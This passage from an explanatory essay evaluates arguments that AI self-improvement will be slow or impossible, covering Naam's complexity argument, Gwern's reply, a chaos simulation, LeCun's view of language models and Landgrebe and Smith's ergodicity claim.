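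To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it includes patterns no method can learn. People carry out some very complicated procedures with pen and paper, but Guerzhoy thinks that code for the hardest of these probably exists already, and a machine could learn from it. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, so it may still turn out to be intractable.

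Even if the theorem were repaired, it would have little bearing on a singularity, because it concerns imitating people. An automated researcher has to produce better AI, whether or not it works as a human would. Companies already train models partly on problems with checkable answers, which requires no record of what a person did.

van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems built in the next few decades will be nothing like a human mind, and that rigorous tests will expose the difference. So far this seems at least partly right. The agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers abandoned their exploration within hours, which few researchers with days left would do. But the same model found better training methods than 28 human researchers proposed, so behaving differently from people doesn't make an AI less capable. The prediction is also hard to refute, because van Rooij and colleagues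 say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

### Whether hard problems limit smarter machines

Ramez Naam, who disputes METR's account of progress at Anthropic, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that designing a smarter mind gets disproportionately harder as the mind gets smarter. His example was computational chemistry, including the problem of how proteins fold. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules was still hard because the work grows steeply with their size.

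Naam supposed that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work. He wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He seems to have got this figure by dividing √2 by 2, which assumes that a designer of intelligence 2 can build a mind of intelligence √2 at most. By that rule, the original team, with an intelligence of 1, could not have built an AI smarter than themselves.

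A follow-up essay avoids this mistake by starting with a designer of intelligence 1 that can build one of intelligence 2. Under the *N*² rule, the next designs have intelligences of about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach 4 without passing it.

That ceiling exists only because each designer gets the same fixed resources and starts from nothing. If each AI could build on the work of the one before, an AI twice as intelligent would do twice as much work a year, but each further unit of intelligence would also take about twice as much work. Intelligence would then have no ceiling, but it would rise by the same amount every year rather than accelerate. Naam's conclusion that there would be no runaway would therefore still hold if the *N*² rule is right.

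Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that theories of computational difficulty can't establish such a rule. They mostly describe how long it takes to find a perfect answer in the worst case, and useful work rarely requires a perfect answer. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, is intractable in general. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, and a delivery company would gain almost nothing from closing that gap.

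Naam's own example of protein folding later supported Gwern's view. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from known examples, without simulating the physics of folding. The worst cases are as hard as ever, but the proteins in living things aren't among them because they have evolved to fold reliably.

Gwern also points out that two machines can face equally hard problems and still differ greatly in speed. How much extra speed helps depends on how steeply the difficulty rises with the size of the problem. Under the *N*² rule, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times as large. If the work doubled with each extra unit of size, the same increase in speed would add only about ten units.

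Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied that it would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8 per cent. A narrow advantage matters less in research, which isn't a contest with one winner. It could still accumulate over many steps, since being 5 per cent better at each of ten stages whose effects multiply would raise output by 63 per cent.

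Gwern finds a similar weakness in an argument by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. Myhrvold wrote that people who advance the boundary of computationally hard problems need not fear running out of work, at least for now, and he gave chess and Go as examples of what AI could already do. But chess and Go are computationally hard problems too. AI has since also produced new mathematics without any general method for solving every hard problem.

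Naam's forecast that AI would not ascend "in the blink of an eye" has held up so far. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of the pace, which is far from an overnight explosion. His theoretical argument has held up less well, because a list of hard problems can't show how difficult it is to improve AI. Researchers have to measure that difficulty, and Naam's recent essays rely on measurements instead.

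### A simulation that becomes unstable

*Over the Edge of Chaos?* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI systems might become erratic once they are too complex. The idea comes partly from the neuroscience hypothesis that brains work best at a critical point between order and disorder. A brain pushed too far beyond that point may have a seizure.

They simulated AI systems as sets of scores on 2, 5, 10 or 20 imaginary benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect score. Each score started somewhere between 0 and 0.7, and the average score stood for the system's complexity. The scores changed according to two rules:

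- While the average is below 0.8, scores tend to rise by small random amounts.
- Once it passes 0.8, random changes replace these gains, and they are as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

The simulated systems become unstable only because the second rule makes them so, and Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.8 is arbitrary. They also built a detector, which identified the change within ten steps in about 63 per cent of test runs with two benchmarks and 95.5 per cent with twenty. This shows that the detector can find a change they built into the simulation, but not that real AI systems ever undergo one.

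Another problem with using scores to represent complexity is that whether a model has passed the threshold depends on which tests are used. The same model might average 0.9 on an old set of tests and 0.2 on a harder one.

Results from later models give the theory little support. If these models behaved like the simulation, their scores would swing up and down from one model to the next. Instead, Anthropic's tests of AI research became less useful because models scored too high on them. A higher threshold might exist, but the paper gives no way to locate it before a system crosses it.

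Susnjak and colleagues thought that language models were more likely to level off before they reached such a threshold. Their reasons were that models spend the same computation on every token however hard the question is, that good text is running out, and that one study found models needed exponentially more data to keep improving at a steady rate. The predicted plateau hadn't arrived by late 2026. Reasoning models now write more intermediate steps for harder problems, and practice environments supply training data that doesn't have to come from the Internet. The warning about data may still prove right for work whose results are hard to check.

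### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks that recognise images, also expects language models to fall short, calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His claim is only about language models, and in a 2022 paper he proposed a different kind of machine, which would learn how the world works and plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

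Susnjak and colleagues cite that paper for the view that language models can manage quick, intuitive responses but not slow, deliberate reasoning. This has proved false of later models, which can now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and can plan and run experiments for days.

His broader claim has not been refuted, because no language model yet matches capable people across most cognitive work. But the claim is becoming harder to test. Leading AI systems began as language models, but companies now also train them on images, let them practise in simulated environments and give them tools. If one of these systems reached human level, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still a language model.

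Even if LeCun is right, a singularity could still begin with language models. If they became good enough to automate AI research, they might find the better method themselves. But if choosing research problems and recognising when an approach has failed require the kind of understanding LeCun says language models lack, people will have to keep doing that work until somebody invents the better method.

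### The claim that no machine will ever succeed

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever achieve AGI by any method. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being.

This argument relies on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. An example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the average holding is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about 0.5 per cent of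 it.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic because it keeps producing situations that past data don't represent. Machine learning guarantees good performance only when new data follow the same pattern as the training data. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would need no training data, but it would require the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure.

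The weak step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the inference that an AI will certainly fail in new situations because nothing guarantees that it will succeed. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation. Evolution produced that ability without a mathematical model of the brain. An AI with the same ability wouldn't have to be a model of a brain, and their argument doesn't show that engineers can't find a way to build such an AI.

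Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence of progress. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that some models could reproduce the benchmark's solutions from memory, which makes them look more capable than they are. However, some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers and so understated what models can do. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible.

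Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines will fail constantly renewed tests made of material absent from their training. As a general claim, this is already false, because OpenAI's models produced an improved AMD chip design that can't have been in their training data. The agents' failure on two unpublished research questions is better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith, though two failures can't establish a permanent limit.

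Their universal claim is harder to test. A single AGI would refute it, but no number of failures could prove it, because the next machine might succeed. Even if the claim is true, rapid self-improvement might still be possible. Much AI research consists of making programs faster or raising their scores on a fixed test, and these problems often resemble one another. An AI that could do only such work wouldn't be an AGI, but it might keep improving its own software until it needed a person to choose a new kind of problem.
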